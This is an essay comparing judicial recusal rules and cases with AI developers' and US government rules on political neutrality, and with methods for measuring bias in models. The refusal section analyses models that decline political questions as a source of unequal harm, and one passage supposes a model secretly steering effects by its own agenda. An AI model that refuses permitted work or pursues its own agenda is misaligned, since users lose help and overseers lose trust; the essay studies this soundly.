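Roberts's thirteenth question was whether the judge's vote had to be decisive. The Court held that it did not in *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016). The state's chief justice had approved seeking the death penalty in that case years earlier, as district attorney, and the Court ruled that his participation required a new hearing even if his vote had not changed the result. Caperton also got a new hearing, but in November 2009 the West Virginia court, sitting without Benjamin, ruled for Massey again.

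### One justice short in Oklahoma

Unlike West Virginia's high court, the US Supreme Court cannot replace a justice who withdraws. In 2025 it considered whether Oklahoma could fund St. Isidore of Seville, which would have been the country's first religious charter school. Oklahoma's highest court had ruled against the school. Justice Amy Coney Barrett withdrew in January without giving a reason. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Deadlocks in Loss for Religious Charter School* (2025) notes that she is a close friend of one of the school's key advisers, while the American Constitution Society (2025) mentions her past relationship with a law school clinic involved in the case.

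On 22 May 2025, the remaining eight justices of the U.S. Supreme Court split evenly in *Oklahoma Statewide Charter School Board v. Drummond*, so neither outcome had the five votes it needed (Howe, 2025, *Split Supreme Court blocks first religious charter school in Oklahoma*). The Court's reasoning consists of one sentence: "The judgment is affirmed by an equally divided Court." The Oklahoma ruling therefore stood, but the tie set no national precedent.

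A tie favors the party that won in the lower court, because the party appealing needs five votes to overturn the ruling whether nine justices sit or eight. The table shows how a ninth justice's withdrawal affects the result.

| Votes of the other eight | Ninth votes to reverse | Ninth votes to affirm | Ninth withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to reverse, 3 to affirm | Reversed | Reversed | Reversed |
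| 4 to reverse, 4 to affirm | Reversed | Affirmed | Affirmed |
| 3 to reverse, 5 to affirm | Affirmed | Affirmed | Affirmed |

Assuming that the other eight vote the same way regardless, a judge's withdrawal can make the appealing party lose a case it would have won, but never win one it would have lost. In the Oklahoma case, the school's side was appealing. If Barrett would have supported the school, it lost because she withdrew. If she would have opposed it, the school would have lost anyway, and its opponents missed a ruling that would have bound every state. Observers at the oral argument had thought that a majority was open to the school, but nobody outside the Court knows how she would have voted. The reported reason for doubting her impartiality was a friendship on the school's side, so a step meant to prevent favouritism towards the school may have caused its defeat.

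### The duty to sit

American judges have long held that they have a duty to hear the cases that come before them. Justice William Rehnquist relied on this duty in 1972 in *Laird v. Tatum*, a case about army surveillance of civilians. As a Justice Department official, he had defended the government's position before Congress. After the Court decided the case 5–4 with his vote, the losing side asked him to withdraw. He refused, and pointed out that a tie would have left the legal question unsettled. Congress rewrote section 455 two years later, partly to stop judges from using the duty to sit to resolve close questions about their own impartiality. Judges still have a weaker duty not to withdraw without a good reason. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, therefore treats the duty to decide and the duty to disqualify as duties to be balanced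 against each other.

Without this duty, judges could avoid unpopular cases, and parties could remove judges they disliked by making weak accusations. The duty matters most on a court that cannot replace a judge who withdraws, as Scalia argued in 2004. He had gone duck hunting with Vice President Dick Cheney while a case about the records of Cheney's energy policy group was before the Court. The Sierra Club, an environmental organisation on the other side, asked Scalia to withdraw. He replied that since he did not believe anyone could reasonably question his impartiality, "I do not think it would be proper for me to recuse" (quoted in *Duck Hunting, Deliberating, and Disqualification*, a law journal note).

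Scalia's memorandum rejected the Sierra Club's suggestion that he resolve any doubt in favour of withdrawing. He wrote that on an appeals court another judge would take his place and the case would go on normally, but on the Supreme Court the remaining eight justices might be unable to decide it. Because the party appealing needs five votes, his withdrawal would have the same effect on the result as a vote against that party, in this case Cheney.

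Scalia was right that his withdrawal would leave eight justices, who could tie, but that does not show he was impartial. A tie would do the same harm whether a justice had gone hunting with one party or owned half of a company in the case. The risk of a tie is a reason to require more than a trivial doubt before a justice withdraws, but it cannot excuse a serious conflict. A justice who weighs that risk is also considering how recusal would affect the parties, although recusal is meant to keep such considerations away from a judge whose motives are in doubt. The Court sent Cheney's case back to the lower court by seven votes to two, so the vote was not close to a tie.

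When every available judge has a conflict of interest, the rule of necessity allows a judge to hear the case anyway, because otherwise nobody could. The Supreme Court applied the rule in *United States v. Will* (1980), when federal judges sued over laws that had cancelled their pay rises. Every federal judge, including the justices, had a financial interest in the outcome, which would ordinarily have disqualified them. The justices heard the case and decided that the cancellations were unconstitutional in two of the four years in dispute.

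Courts do not apply the rule of necessity every time they run short of judges. In May 2025 the Court considered a petition from a writer who had accused Ta-Nehisi Coates of copying his book. The defendants included Penguin Random House, which had published books by four of the justices. Those four and a fifth justice withdrew, leaving the Court without the six it needs to act. By law, the lower court's ruling for Coates and the publisher then stood, as it would after a tie. Penguin Random House therefore won at the last stage because justices it had published stepped aside. A full Court would very likely have rejected the petition anyway, since by Roberts's figures in *Caperton* it granted only about 1.1 per cent of petitions.

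### The Supreme Court's code

The justices adopted their first formal code of conduct in November 2023. It repeats the standard in section 455, but it also presumes that justices are impartial, obliges them to sit unless disqualified, and allows the rule of necessity to override disqualification. The commentary gives the risk of ties as a reason for caution about withdrawing. It adds that a withdrawal makes it harder to get a hearing, since a petitioner then needs four votes from eight justices instead of nine.

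No outside body enforces the code, and each justice still decides whether to withdraw, as FindLaw points out. People for the American Way's *Demand Real Ethics Rules for Supreme Court Justices* (2026), a campaign petition, asks Congress for a binding, enforceable code. An outside reviewer would be better placed than the justice to judge appearances. But the reviewer's decision would sometimes determine which side gets a fifth vote, so choosing the reviewer would become a political fight.

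The Supreme Court's checks for financial conflicts have improved. *Supreme Court updates recusals process* (Howe, 2026) describes software, announced in February 2026, that compares the parties and lawyers in each case with lists drawn up by each justice's staff. Since 16 March, parties have had to supply fuller lists of who is involved, with stock ticker symbols. Lower courts had used such software since 2007, according to *The (Few) Positive Steps the Justices Have Taken on Ethics* (2026), a list kept by Fix the Court, which campaigns for stricter rules.

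Justice Samuel Alito has withdrawn from cases because of his shareholdings. In January 2026 he withdrew from a case about oil companies and damage to the Louisiana coast less than a week before the oral argument. He owned stock in a company that had said it would not take part in the Supreme Court proceedings but was still a party in the lower court. On 28 September he withdrew from *Suncor v. Boulder County*, on whether energy companies are liable for harm from climate change. In *Justice and Justices’ Investments Should Be Blind*, Turley (2026) counts it among the term's most important cases. If the remaining justices split evenly, a Colorado ruling that let the county's suit go ahead would stand. A justice who owned only broad investment funds would avoid most such conflicts without depriving either side of a vote. Howe, citing Fix the Court, reported in February that only Alito and Roberts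 still owned individual stocks.

Software can do little about conflicts that arise from friendships, and it cannot be used to explain to the public why a justice withdrew. Fix the Court notes that only Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson give reasons. The fair-minded observer is supposed to be informed, but Barrett did not explain her withdrawal from the Oklahoma case, so the public had to guess why. In October 2026, four justices withdrew from another petition involving Penguin Random House. Johnson (2026) reported in *Supreme Court recusals over books raise questions about policy* that the dispute had drawn fresh attention to how the Court handles recusals.

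### Why the replacement matters

Recusal rules protect behavioural neutrality by removing judges who have an unusual reason to favour one side, but they do not guarantee outcome neutrality. They also protect a form of perceived neutrality, judged from the viewpoint of a reasonable observer rather than by actual public opinion. When Caperton produced a poll in which more than 67 per cent of West Virginians doubted that Benjamin would be fair, Benjamin dismissed it as unreliable, and the Supreme Court's reasoning did not depend on it.

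Whether a withdrawal distorts the result depends on who, if anyone, takes the judge's place. The natural baseline is the decision that a court without the conflict would have reached. Suppose the other eight judges are evenly split, and the ninth seat goes to someone drawn at random from a pool in which 40 per cent would vote to reverse. The appealing party then has a 40 per cent chance of winning, compared with none if the seat stays empty. If the replacement disagrees with the judge who withdrew, the difference is between two impartial opinions, and neither party could have known before the draw whom it would help.

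Replacing a recused judge also gives parties less reason to misuse recusal. The Sierra Club had won in the court below, so an empty seat could only have helped it. Its complaint about the hunting trip may have been sincere, but a party in that position has a reason to complain even about a judge it thinks is fair. If a randomly chosen colleague fills the seat, the party gains only when it expects that colleague to be more favourable.

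The method of choosing a replacement therefore needs to be neutral too. Benjamin's selection of two replacements in *Caperton* was troubling for this reason, even though their votes cancelled out. In 2010 Senator Patrick Leahy introduced a bill, which Congress did not pass, to let retired justices fill in on the Supreme Court. The sitting justices would have chosen the replacement, knowing a good deal about how each candidate was likely to vote. Drawing lots among the willing retired justices would have been safer, but only a handful are alive at any time, so the pool might lean heavily to one side.

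## What AI developers' specifications and US rules ask of models

AI developers mostly write the rules for their own models and can change them at any time, whereas judges do not write the law on recusal. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four updates to the company's Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, and a fifth followed in October.

OpenAI published the current edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and introduced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This edition groups the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new text similar to an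 older one in philosophy and practice, and found the company's "red line" commitments unchanged. But OpenAI did adjust some defaults, so individual sentences in the edition of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) may no longer apply.

Anthropic set out its ideals for political conversations in November 2025, in the post that reported its bias tests. The US government has rules only for models that it buys. *Executive Order 14319* (Trump, 2025) set two principles for these models in July 2025. In December, the director of the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the principles (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*).

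| Document | What the clause requires | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Describe significant views fairly, with the strongest arguments for each | Conduct |
| | Never try to steer users in pursuit of the model's own agenda | Aim, with examples of conduct |
| | Apply the same standards to similar situations | Conduct |
| | If pressed to pick a side, add that the answer may not reflect the developer's view | Appearance |
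| | Keep the models from being a tool for targeted manipulation or for eroding civic participation | Conduct and effect |
| OpenAI, October 2026, as reported by Newsroom America | Adopt a perspective on explicit request, but do not guess which one the user wants to hear | Conduct |
| Anthropic's ideals | Volunteer no political opinions, and prefer balanced information | Conduct |
| | Be accurate and comprehensive on any topic | Conduct |
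| | Make the best case for most viewpoints, in terms their supporters would recognise | Conduct, judged by perception |
| | Represent several perspectives where no consensus exists | Conduct |
| | Prefer neutral terms to loaded ones | Conduct |
| | Engage respectfully, without unsolicited judgment or persuasion | Conduct |
| Anthropic's trained traits | Produce no rhetoric that could unduly alter political views | Effect |
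| | Answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal | Appearance |
| | Do not try to influence people's views on sensitive topics | Aim |
| Trump's order | Answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty | Conduct |
| | Do not manipulate responses in favour of ideological dogmas | Conduct |
| | Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments that users cannot see | Aim |

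Most of these clauses govern conduct. Several govern aim or appearance, and two mention effects, but none requires a model to help or harm opposing sides equally.

### OpenAI's default of objectivity

OpenAI's clause on objectivity sets different requirements for different kinds of question. If a user asks whether the Earth is flat, the model should give the answer with the strongest scientific support. If the question is whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. If the question is whether slavery should be legal, it should clearly answer that slavery is wrong.

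OpenAI reserves this last kind of answer for violations of fundamental human rights, much as British law lets a broadcaster be partial to basic democratic principles. The boundary works well for slavery but less well for abortion, which some people think violates a fundamental right and others think is one. A model cannot classify abortion by asking whether it violates a fundamental right, because the two sides disagree about the answer.

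On topics with several perspectives, the model should give the strongest arguments for each significant view and divide its attention according to how widely people accept each view and how good the evidence for it is. This resembles due weight in British broadcasting, but a widely accepted view can have weak evidence. Suppose 70 per cent of a town's residents believe that the water supply is making them ill, but nine out of ten studies find no link. If the model went by acceptance, it would spend most of its answer on the residents' belief, but OpenAI's rule for factual questions implies that it should go by evidence and spend most of the answer on the studies. Evidence settles much less about euthanasia, so a minority's moral view may get less attention there simply because fewer people hold it.

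An answer can break the rule without containing a false statement. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The bad answer lists only the ethical, environmental and social advantages of adoption. The good one also mentions that a breeder's dog has a known health history, which may matter to a buyer who needs a service dog.

Another clause forbids the model to "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own". This clause is about the model's aim, and it is hard to say what would count as one. OpenAI makes the clause easier to apply by listing forms that steering could take, including concealing relevant facts, selectively emphasising some viewpoints, and refusing to engage with controversial topics. A tester can look for these in an answer without deciding whether the model intended anything.

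The first Model Spec, in 2024, had a simpler default: "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Read literally, it discouraged a model from talking a user out of believing that the Earth is flat. In February 2025 OpenAI presented a section called "Seek the truth together", which in the October 2025 edition contains the clauses on agendas and objectivity. The change was smaller than the new title suggests, because under the October 2025 edition the model should still support users' explorations without trying to influence their conclusions. It may explain that a theory has no factual support, but it should not "try to persuade the user". Explaining why a belief is false is usually an attempt at persuasion, so the two are hard to separate.

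### What developers and users may override

OpenAI's specification gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a root rule, either in a conversation or in a product built on the model. Developers and users can override a user-level rule, but only explicitly. Implicit cues from context can also override the weakest rules, called guidelines. The October 2025 edition put objectivity at user level, so that rule would allow a think tank to build an assistant that argues only for lower taxes.

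OpenAI makes fairness a root rule. In its example, a model grades two identical proofs of Pythagoras' theorem, one from a student called Mike and the other from a student called Maria, and breaks the rule if it gives Mike 5 out of 5 and Maria 4.5. This is a side-swap test in which only the student's name changes. The clause mentions demographic details and protected traits but not political opinions. Its general requirement to apply the same standards in similar situations might cover a model that marked conservative students' essays more harshly, but OpenAI gives no such example.

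Developers have less freedom inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's own chatbot, because its users expect objectivity. There, the model must not let a third party's customisation introduce biases or omissions that could make it harder for users to form informed opinions.

Newsroom America reports that under the current edition, users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely because it infers they would like it. That rules out the covert form of what Fisher and colleagues call reflective neutrality, in which each user gets a model that shares their bias. A user in Texas and a user in Vermont who ask the same question about gun control should get the same substance, unless one of them asks for something else.

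The August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for neutrality because political questions often contain such premises. For example, a user who asks why a party stole an election assumes that it did, and a model that only listed possible motives would accept one side's account of the facts.

### Anthropic's ideals and trained traits

Nearly all of Anthropic's six ideals are about conduct, and a tester could check most of them by reading a transcript. Two apply only to unsolicited opinions, judgments or persuasion, so a user can still request and get a persuasive speech.

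The ideal of making the best case for each side refers to the Ideological Turing Test, which a model passes if it can describe a position in terms that the position's supporters would recognise and support. The test measures the model's conduct through those supporters' perceptions, but it is narrower than a test of perceived neutrality. A supporter of gun control may think the model described gun control perfectly and still feel that the answer as a whole favoured the other side.

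Claude should use neutral terminology "where possible", but some topics have no agreed neutral term. A model can write "estate tax" instead of "death tax", the name opponents of the tax use. People who disagree about abortion, however, also disagree about whether "fetus" or "unborn child" is neutral.

Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning to train Claude towards certain character traits, rewarding responses that are closer to them. It published seven examples related to politics, written in the first person, and said it had used such traits since early 2024. One example rules out rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", sow division or serve as political advertising. This is the clearest reference to effects in either company's rules on political answers.

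The word "unduly" limits this clause a good deal. If Claude gives a user accurate crime figures and the user abandons a belief about immigration, the effect is presumably not undue, but it would be if Claude had changed the user's mind by inventing a crime. The difference lies in what Claude wrote, so anyone applying even this clause first has to judge Claude's conduct.

The trait is also hard to reconcile with the ideal of making the best case for most viewpoints, because a strong speech for a carbon tax could easily end up in an advertisement. Anthropic calls the traits experimental and says it regularly revises them, so the older wording may be more cautious than the newer ideals. A model trained on both might write the speech for one user and refuse it to another, depending on which it gave more weight.

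A third problem comes from the aim that nobody should be able to identify Claude as conservative or liberal. If a well-supported finding is popular with only one party, stating it plainly can make the model sound like a member of that party. Avoiding that impression would require vagueness, which conflicts with accuracy. Anthropic wants Claude to meet both standards but does not rank them in the post.

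Another trait is that Claude should inform people, not push them to challenge their perspectives. This is close to the default that OpenAI replaced. Neither company has found a stable way to tell a model to correct errors while leaving opinions alone, perhaps because many political opinions depend on errors.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which he says emphasises character and virtue. Rules of action are easier to classify and audit. A trait such as fairness may work better in cases nobody foresaw, but outsiders will find it harder to show that a particular answer violated it.

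The ideals apply on Anthropic's own platforms. Businesses that use Claude through its API may configure it to reflect their own values, as long as they follow the usage policy. For both companies, then, political neutrality is largely a default for the company's own chatbot, and the same model may be running under partisan instructions in someone else's product.

### The US order on "woke AI"

Trump's order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which means models must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second is ideological neutrality, which means models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of ideological dogmas. The order's one example of such a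 dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

The second principle also forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user's prompt calls for those judgments or the user can readily find out about them. This rule applies only to intentional bias, so it does not cover bias that a model picks up unintentionally from its training text. A model with unintentional bias could still break the truth-seeking principle by giving false answers, but its answers can be slanted in tone or emphasis without being false.

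Under the exception for visible judgments, however, a developer can build in a slant on purpose and comply by disclosing it. The order lets vendors disclose it through the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. Fisher and colleagues call this system transparency. The exception gives developers a commercial reason to publish their rules. Some system prompts were already public, and Anthropic ran xAI's Grok 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with theirs when it compared models in 2025.

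The order's own wording is not neutral. It calls DEI "one of the most pervasive and destructive" ideologies and names no dogma from the right. Its account of DEI includes discrimination by race or sex, which a neutral rule could forbid for everyone, but also the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A vendor could reasonably wonder whether a model may explain the research on unconscious bias. Formally, the ban on dogmas covers every ideology, since DEI is only an example, and an official who applied it evenly would reject a model that inserted nationalist slogans into its answers. But a vendor who has read the order would expect a complaint about DEI to be more likely than one about nationalism.

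The reasons given are three incidents. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, in the images it produced, which is mainly a failure of accuracy. A second refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. Assuming the report is accurate, this is a failed side-swap test and good evidence of unequal conduct. A third asserted that a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's October 2025 edition has an almost identical example, in which the user demands a one-word answer and the correct one is "Yes".

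The order states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A person who gets a slanted answer from an agency's chatbot can complain, but has no right comparable to a litigant's right to challenge a judge.

### What federal buyers have to check

The order left the practical details to the budget office, which issued its guidance on 11 December 2025. Vought's memo repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI", so its wording of the neutrality principle is even-handed. Because the memo cites and carries out the order, the omission may not change how officials read the rule.

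Agencies must put the principles into every new solicitation or order for a language model. They should also add the principles to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before using an option to extend a contract. AI that a contractor happens to use for its own paperwork is exempt. National security systems are also exempt, although the memo encourages agencies to apply the principles to them.

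At a minimum, an agency must ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. If it needs more assurance, it can ask about system prompts, content filters, training outside the United States, and changes the vendor made to comply with a foreign government's rules. It can also ask for the results of bias tests, and the memo gives paired prompts on political topics as an example. The agency should avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its answers.

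Although the order partly forbids an intention, the evidence is mostly about conduct. A contracting officer cannot discover what an engineer hoped for when choosing training data, but can read an instruction in a system prompt or see that a model wrote 600 words in favour of one party's health policy and 200 in favour of the other's. The memo does not set a score that a model must reach, so two agencies could reach opposite decisions from the same test results without breaking the guidance.

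The order gives a vendor that breaks the terms a reasonable time to correct the problem, and the memo supports termination if the vendor refuses. After termination, the vendor has to pay the costs of taking the model out of service. This gives companies a strong reason to act on complaints quickly, even unfair ones. If most complaints come from one side, these fixes could push a model towards that side even if each one looked reasonable.

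In July 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser who helped design the order, told reporters that the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, would draft contract language. He described the standard as one of accuracy and truthfulness, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In May 2026 the Department of Energy instructed its buyers to apply the requirement to all new solicitations and orders, and gave public trust and institutional credibility as the purpose (Department of Energy acquisition letter, 2026).

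That letter shows that the rule has reached purchasing staff, but not that any model's answers have changed. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, so companies may prefer adding a system prompt to training a separate model for the government. The memo anticipates this by also asking resellers and other intermediaries to disclose any prompts, filters or further training they have added.

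### Where the rules mention effects

Broadly, the binding clauses in OpenAI's specification govern conduct, and effects appear only in the reasons behind them. The October 2025 edition separates instructions to the model from commentary, and its commentary on objectivity gives the goal of an assistant as "to assist humanity, not to shape it". This makes more sense as a statement of aim than as a description of effects, because a system that answers questions for the hundreds of millions of users the document mentions will shape what they believe.

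OpenAI has also explained that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. In a passage of the current edition that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI similarly warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose".

These statements count against outcome neutrality as well as partisanship. Suppose a model noticed that it was giving more help to opponents of a carbon tax than to supporters, because more opponents asked. If it wrote slightly better essays for supporters to even out the effects, it would be pursuing its own view of how the debate should stand, which the clause on agendas forbids. OpenAI's rules therefore probably prohibit a model from seeking equal effects on its own initiative.

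One exception to the pattern is OpenAI's red lines, which commit the company not to allow "eroding participation in civic processes" in any use of its models. This commitment concerns an effect and ranks above almost everything else in the document, but it limits harm and does not compare the two sides. Suppose two candidates have 500 supporters each, and an assistant discourages both groups so that turnout falls by 5 points in each. Each candidate loses 25 votes, so the effect is equal, but the assistant has eroded participation. The reminder service in the earlier example had unequal effects but did not erode participation.

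The value that OpenAI now calls human agency is another exception, since it means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act. So is a rule on side effects, under which models that act in the world should avoid irreversible changes and minimise disruption. Mowshowitz notes that the October 2026 edition moved this rule from root level down to user level. Both the value and the rule concern effects on the user or the surroundings, and a model could follow them perfectly while helping one side of a dispute far more than the other.

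Anthropic's trait about unduly altering political views is the best counterexample, because it concerns effects on politics and Anthropic trains its models on it. Even so, Anthropic is asking Claude here to avoid a kind of influence on anyone, not to influence the left and the right equally.

The American documents fit the expected pattern less well. Their binding terms include a rule about aim, and the reasons they give include little about effects on each side. The order begins with how much AI will affect how Americans learn and get information, but its complaints are about inaccurate or unequal outputs. The budget office's memo and the Department of Energy's letter both give public trust, a matter of perception, as a purpose.

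Nobody has written a rule requiring equal effects, for a practical reason. A developer can compare two essays before releasing a model, but it cannot control who will ask for them or read them. It could promise to measure some of the effects, but none of these clauses requires such measurement.

### Refusal compared with recusal

A model that declines to discuss abortion differs from a judge who withdraws from a case, because the judge is usually replaced and the parties still get a decision. A user whose question is refused has to seek an answer elsewhere without help, perhaps from another model or a library, and may not know that another model would have answered.

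Judges and models also withdraw for different reasons. A judge steps aside because of a particular connection, such as shares in one of the parties, and a colleague without that connection can hear the case. A model that refuses a question about abortion usually does so because of the subject. If that were a good reason, it would apply equally to every other model, and none would be left to answer.

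All three sets of documents treat one-sided refusal as a form of bias. OpenAI lists refusing to engage with controversial topics as a way of steering a user. Anthropic argues that a model which refuses to engage with some arguments may give other arguments an unfair advantage and fail to respect the user's independence. Trump's order gives the example of a model that would celebrate the achievements of every race but one. OpenAI's version is the strictest, since it can apply even when the model refuses both sides. It resembles a judge's duty to sit, which stops judges from withdrawing to avoid difficult cases.

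Refusing both sides of a dispute can affect them unequally. Suppose a city is about to vote on rent control, and a landlords' association and a tenants' group each ask a model to help draft a submission. The model refuses both. The landlords have a law firm and file their submission anyway, while the tenants, who have no money, file a worse one or none. Both groups are where they would have been without the model, but the refusal hurt the tenants much more than the landlords compared with a world in which the model helped everyone who asked.

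OpenAI does make inaction the default in one situation, when two root-level rules conflict. This is sensible when the alternatives might include serious physical harm, because a refusal is easier to reverse than an injury. It would be a bad general rule for politics, because a voter who is refused an answer the day before the vote may not get it in time.

A model comes closest to the position of a judge who owns shares in a party when a user asks about its developer. If a user asks ChatGPT whether the government should break up OpenAI, the user can reasonably doubt its impartiality whatever it answers. Refusing to answer would remove that doubt but could also serve OpenAI, which may prefer that nobody discuss the subject. Courts offer a better precedent, in which a judge declares an interest and lets the parties decide whether to object. A model could similarly state who made it, give its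 best answer and point to independent sources.

The rule of necessity supports the same approach to questions about regulating AI in general. Every leading developer has a stake in such regulation, just as every federal judge had a stake in the case about judges' pay. If all the developers' models declined to discuss it, users would get no help from them on an important question.

Some harmful requests call for only a partial refusal. In September 2025 OpenAI replaced its guidance on refusals with what it calls safe completion, which it expected to make responses near safety boundaries more helpful and transparent. If a campaign asks for messages that exploit the fears of particular voters, for example, the model could decline to write them and offer to explain the candidate's policy to a general audience. To be even-handed, it would have to make the rival campaign the same offer. It should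 also tell users plainly what it has left out, since users who don't know something is missing have no reason to look for it elsewhere.

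## Measuring what is said and refused

One answer rarely shows whether a model treats two sides alike. A user who asks for a speech against a carbon tax never sees the speech the model would have written in favour of it. Likewise, someone who watches one news bulletin can't tell whether last week's gave the other side more time. To find out whether a broadcaster or model follows a rule about conduct, a researcher has to collect many programmes or answers and classify them all the same way.

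### Counting airtime and sources

Media researchers call this method content analysis. They choose a sample, such as every evening bulletin over four weeks, and divide it into units. A unit can be a whole bulletin, a news item, one appearance by a speaker or a second of airtime. People called coders then classify each unit using a written codebook, recording, for instance, who is speaking, for which side, and whether the presenter challenges them.

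The choice of unit can change which side appears to get more coverage. Suppose a week's coverage of a strike includes ten 10-second appearances by union speakers and four 30-second appearances by company speakers. The union has 71 per cent of the appearances, but the company has 55 per cent of the airtime, so either side could cite a correct figure in a complaint.

Counts of appearances also need a baseline. Ministers usually appear more often than their opponents because they take the decisions that make news, so a lead for the governing party is poor evidence of favouritism. A change of government allows a better comparison, because the parties exchange roles. Suppose party A got two appearances for each of party B's while A was in office, and B got four for each of A's once B took over. Coverage then favoured the second government more than the first, but a war or a leadership crisis in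 the second period could explain the difference without any bias.

Coders sometimes disagree, so researchers have two of them classify the same units without seeing each other's work. The percentage on which they agree can mislead. Suppose each coder marks 10 interviews out of 100 as hostile, but they choose the same interview only five times. They agree on 90 per cent of the interviews, mainly because most are plainly not hostile. A statistic called Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

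α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed rate of disagreement, and Dₑ is the rate that randomly shuffling the coders' labels would produce. Here Dₒ is 0.10 and Dₑ is about 0.18, so alpha is about 0.45. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

High agreement between coders shows that the codebook is clear, but not that it measures fairness well. Two coders who only timed the speakers would agree perfectly that a programme was balanced if it gave a vaccine researcher and a microchip theorist equal time. To detect false balance, the codebook has to include a judgment about the evidence, and the coders have to know enough to apply it.

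### A pair of prompts, step by step

Testers of AI models have an advantage over media researchers, because they don't have to wait for a change of government. They can ask for the missing speech. Take a pair of requests about American healthcare, the subject that Anthropic uses to illustrate its own test:

1. The tester writes two requests that differ only in the side they favour, such as "Write a persuasive essay for the Democrats' health policy" and the same request for the Republicans' policy.
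2. The model answers each request in a separate conversation, so neither answer can affect the other.
3. A grader reads both answers and compares their depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.
4. The grader also records whether each answer acknowledges opposing arguments, and whether the model refused to write it.
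5. The tester repeats this for other topics and tasks, then averages the results.

This is the side-swap test with a grader deciding which features of the two answers should match. The grader scores the measures separately because a model can do well on one and badly on another. A model that hedges every persuasive essay will often acknowledge opposing arguments and may be even-handed, but a campaigner from either party would find its essays of little use.

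Anthropic had assessed political bias in each of its models since February 2025, at first by hand. In November 2025 it published an automated version with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The tasks included essays, stories, jokes and questions about evidence. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness and xAI's Grok 4 scored 96. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95 and 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 66.

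Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 per cent of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35 per cent, Grok 4 in 34 per cent and Llama 4 in 31 per cent. Llama 4 refused most often, but only 9 per cent of the time. Even if each refusal had caused a different pair of answers to fail, refusals would account for only 18 per cent of pairs, and Llama 4 failed about 34 per cent. Much of its unevenness must therefore have been in the answers it did write, which a count of refusals would have missed.

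The gap between Llama 4 and the rest is large enough to take seriously. The ranking of the others is less certain, partly because the models ran under different instructions. Claude had its current system prompt, which included instructions to follow the ideals the test measures. Grok and Llama also had their system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably change the scores, so the version of GPT-5 that most of its users see may score higher than its 89 per cent here.

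Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports tests done before release, describes the model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. Three weeks later, on 14 October, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reported a score of 99 per cent for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. On a test of 1,350 pairs, that would mean about 14 failures, compared with about 80 for Sonnet 4.5 a year earlier. This is good evidence that the models improved at what the test measures, but the test can now do little to distinguish one good model from another, so harder pairs would be more informative.

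An even-handedness score doesn't show which side a model favors. If a model fails 80 pairs and the conservative answer is weaker in 40 of them, the failures look like carelessness. If the conservative answer is weaker in all 80, the model has a small but consistent slant, yet its score is the same. A developer could fix this by publishing the number of failures that disadvantage each side.

### How far graders agree

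Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its main grader and checked it against others. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed about even-handedness on 92 per cent of the pairs they both graded. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other 85 per cent of the time, and Anthropic concluded that models were substantially more consistent than people.

These are raw percentages, not corrected for chance, like those of the two coders with the hostile interviews. The six models' scores average about 90 per cent. Two graders who each passed 90 per cent of pairs at random would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An agreement of 92 per cent is therefore only a little more than halfway between chance and perfect agreement, which is decent but much less impressive than the raw figure suggests. The human figure needs the same kind of correction, though the pairs those people graded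 may have had a different pass rate.

Anthropic also compared the overall scores that different graders gave each model. The correlation between the scores given by Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 was 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.76 for opposing views and 0.82 for refusals, where 1 would be a perfect match. There were only six models, and Llama 4 scored far below the rest on even-handedness, so the graders' agreement about Llama 4 could largely explain the high correlation on that measure.

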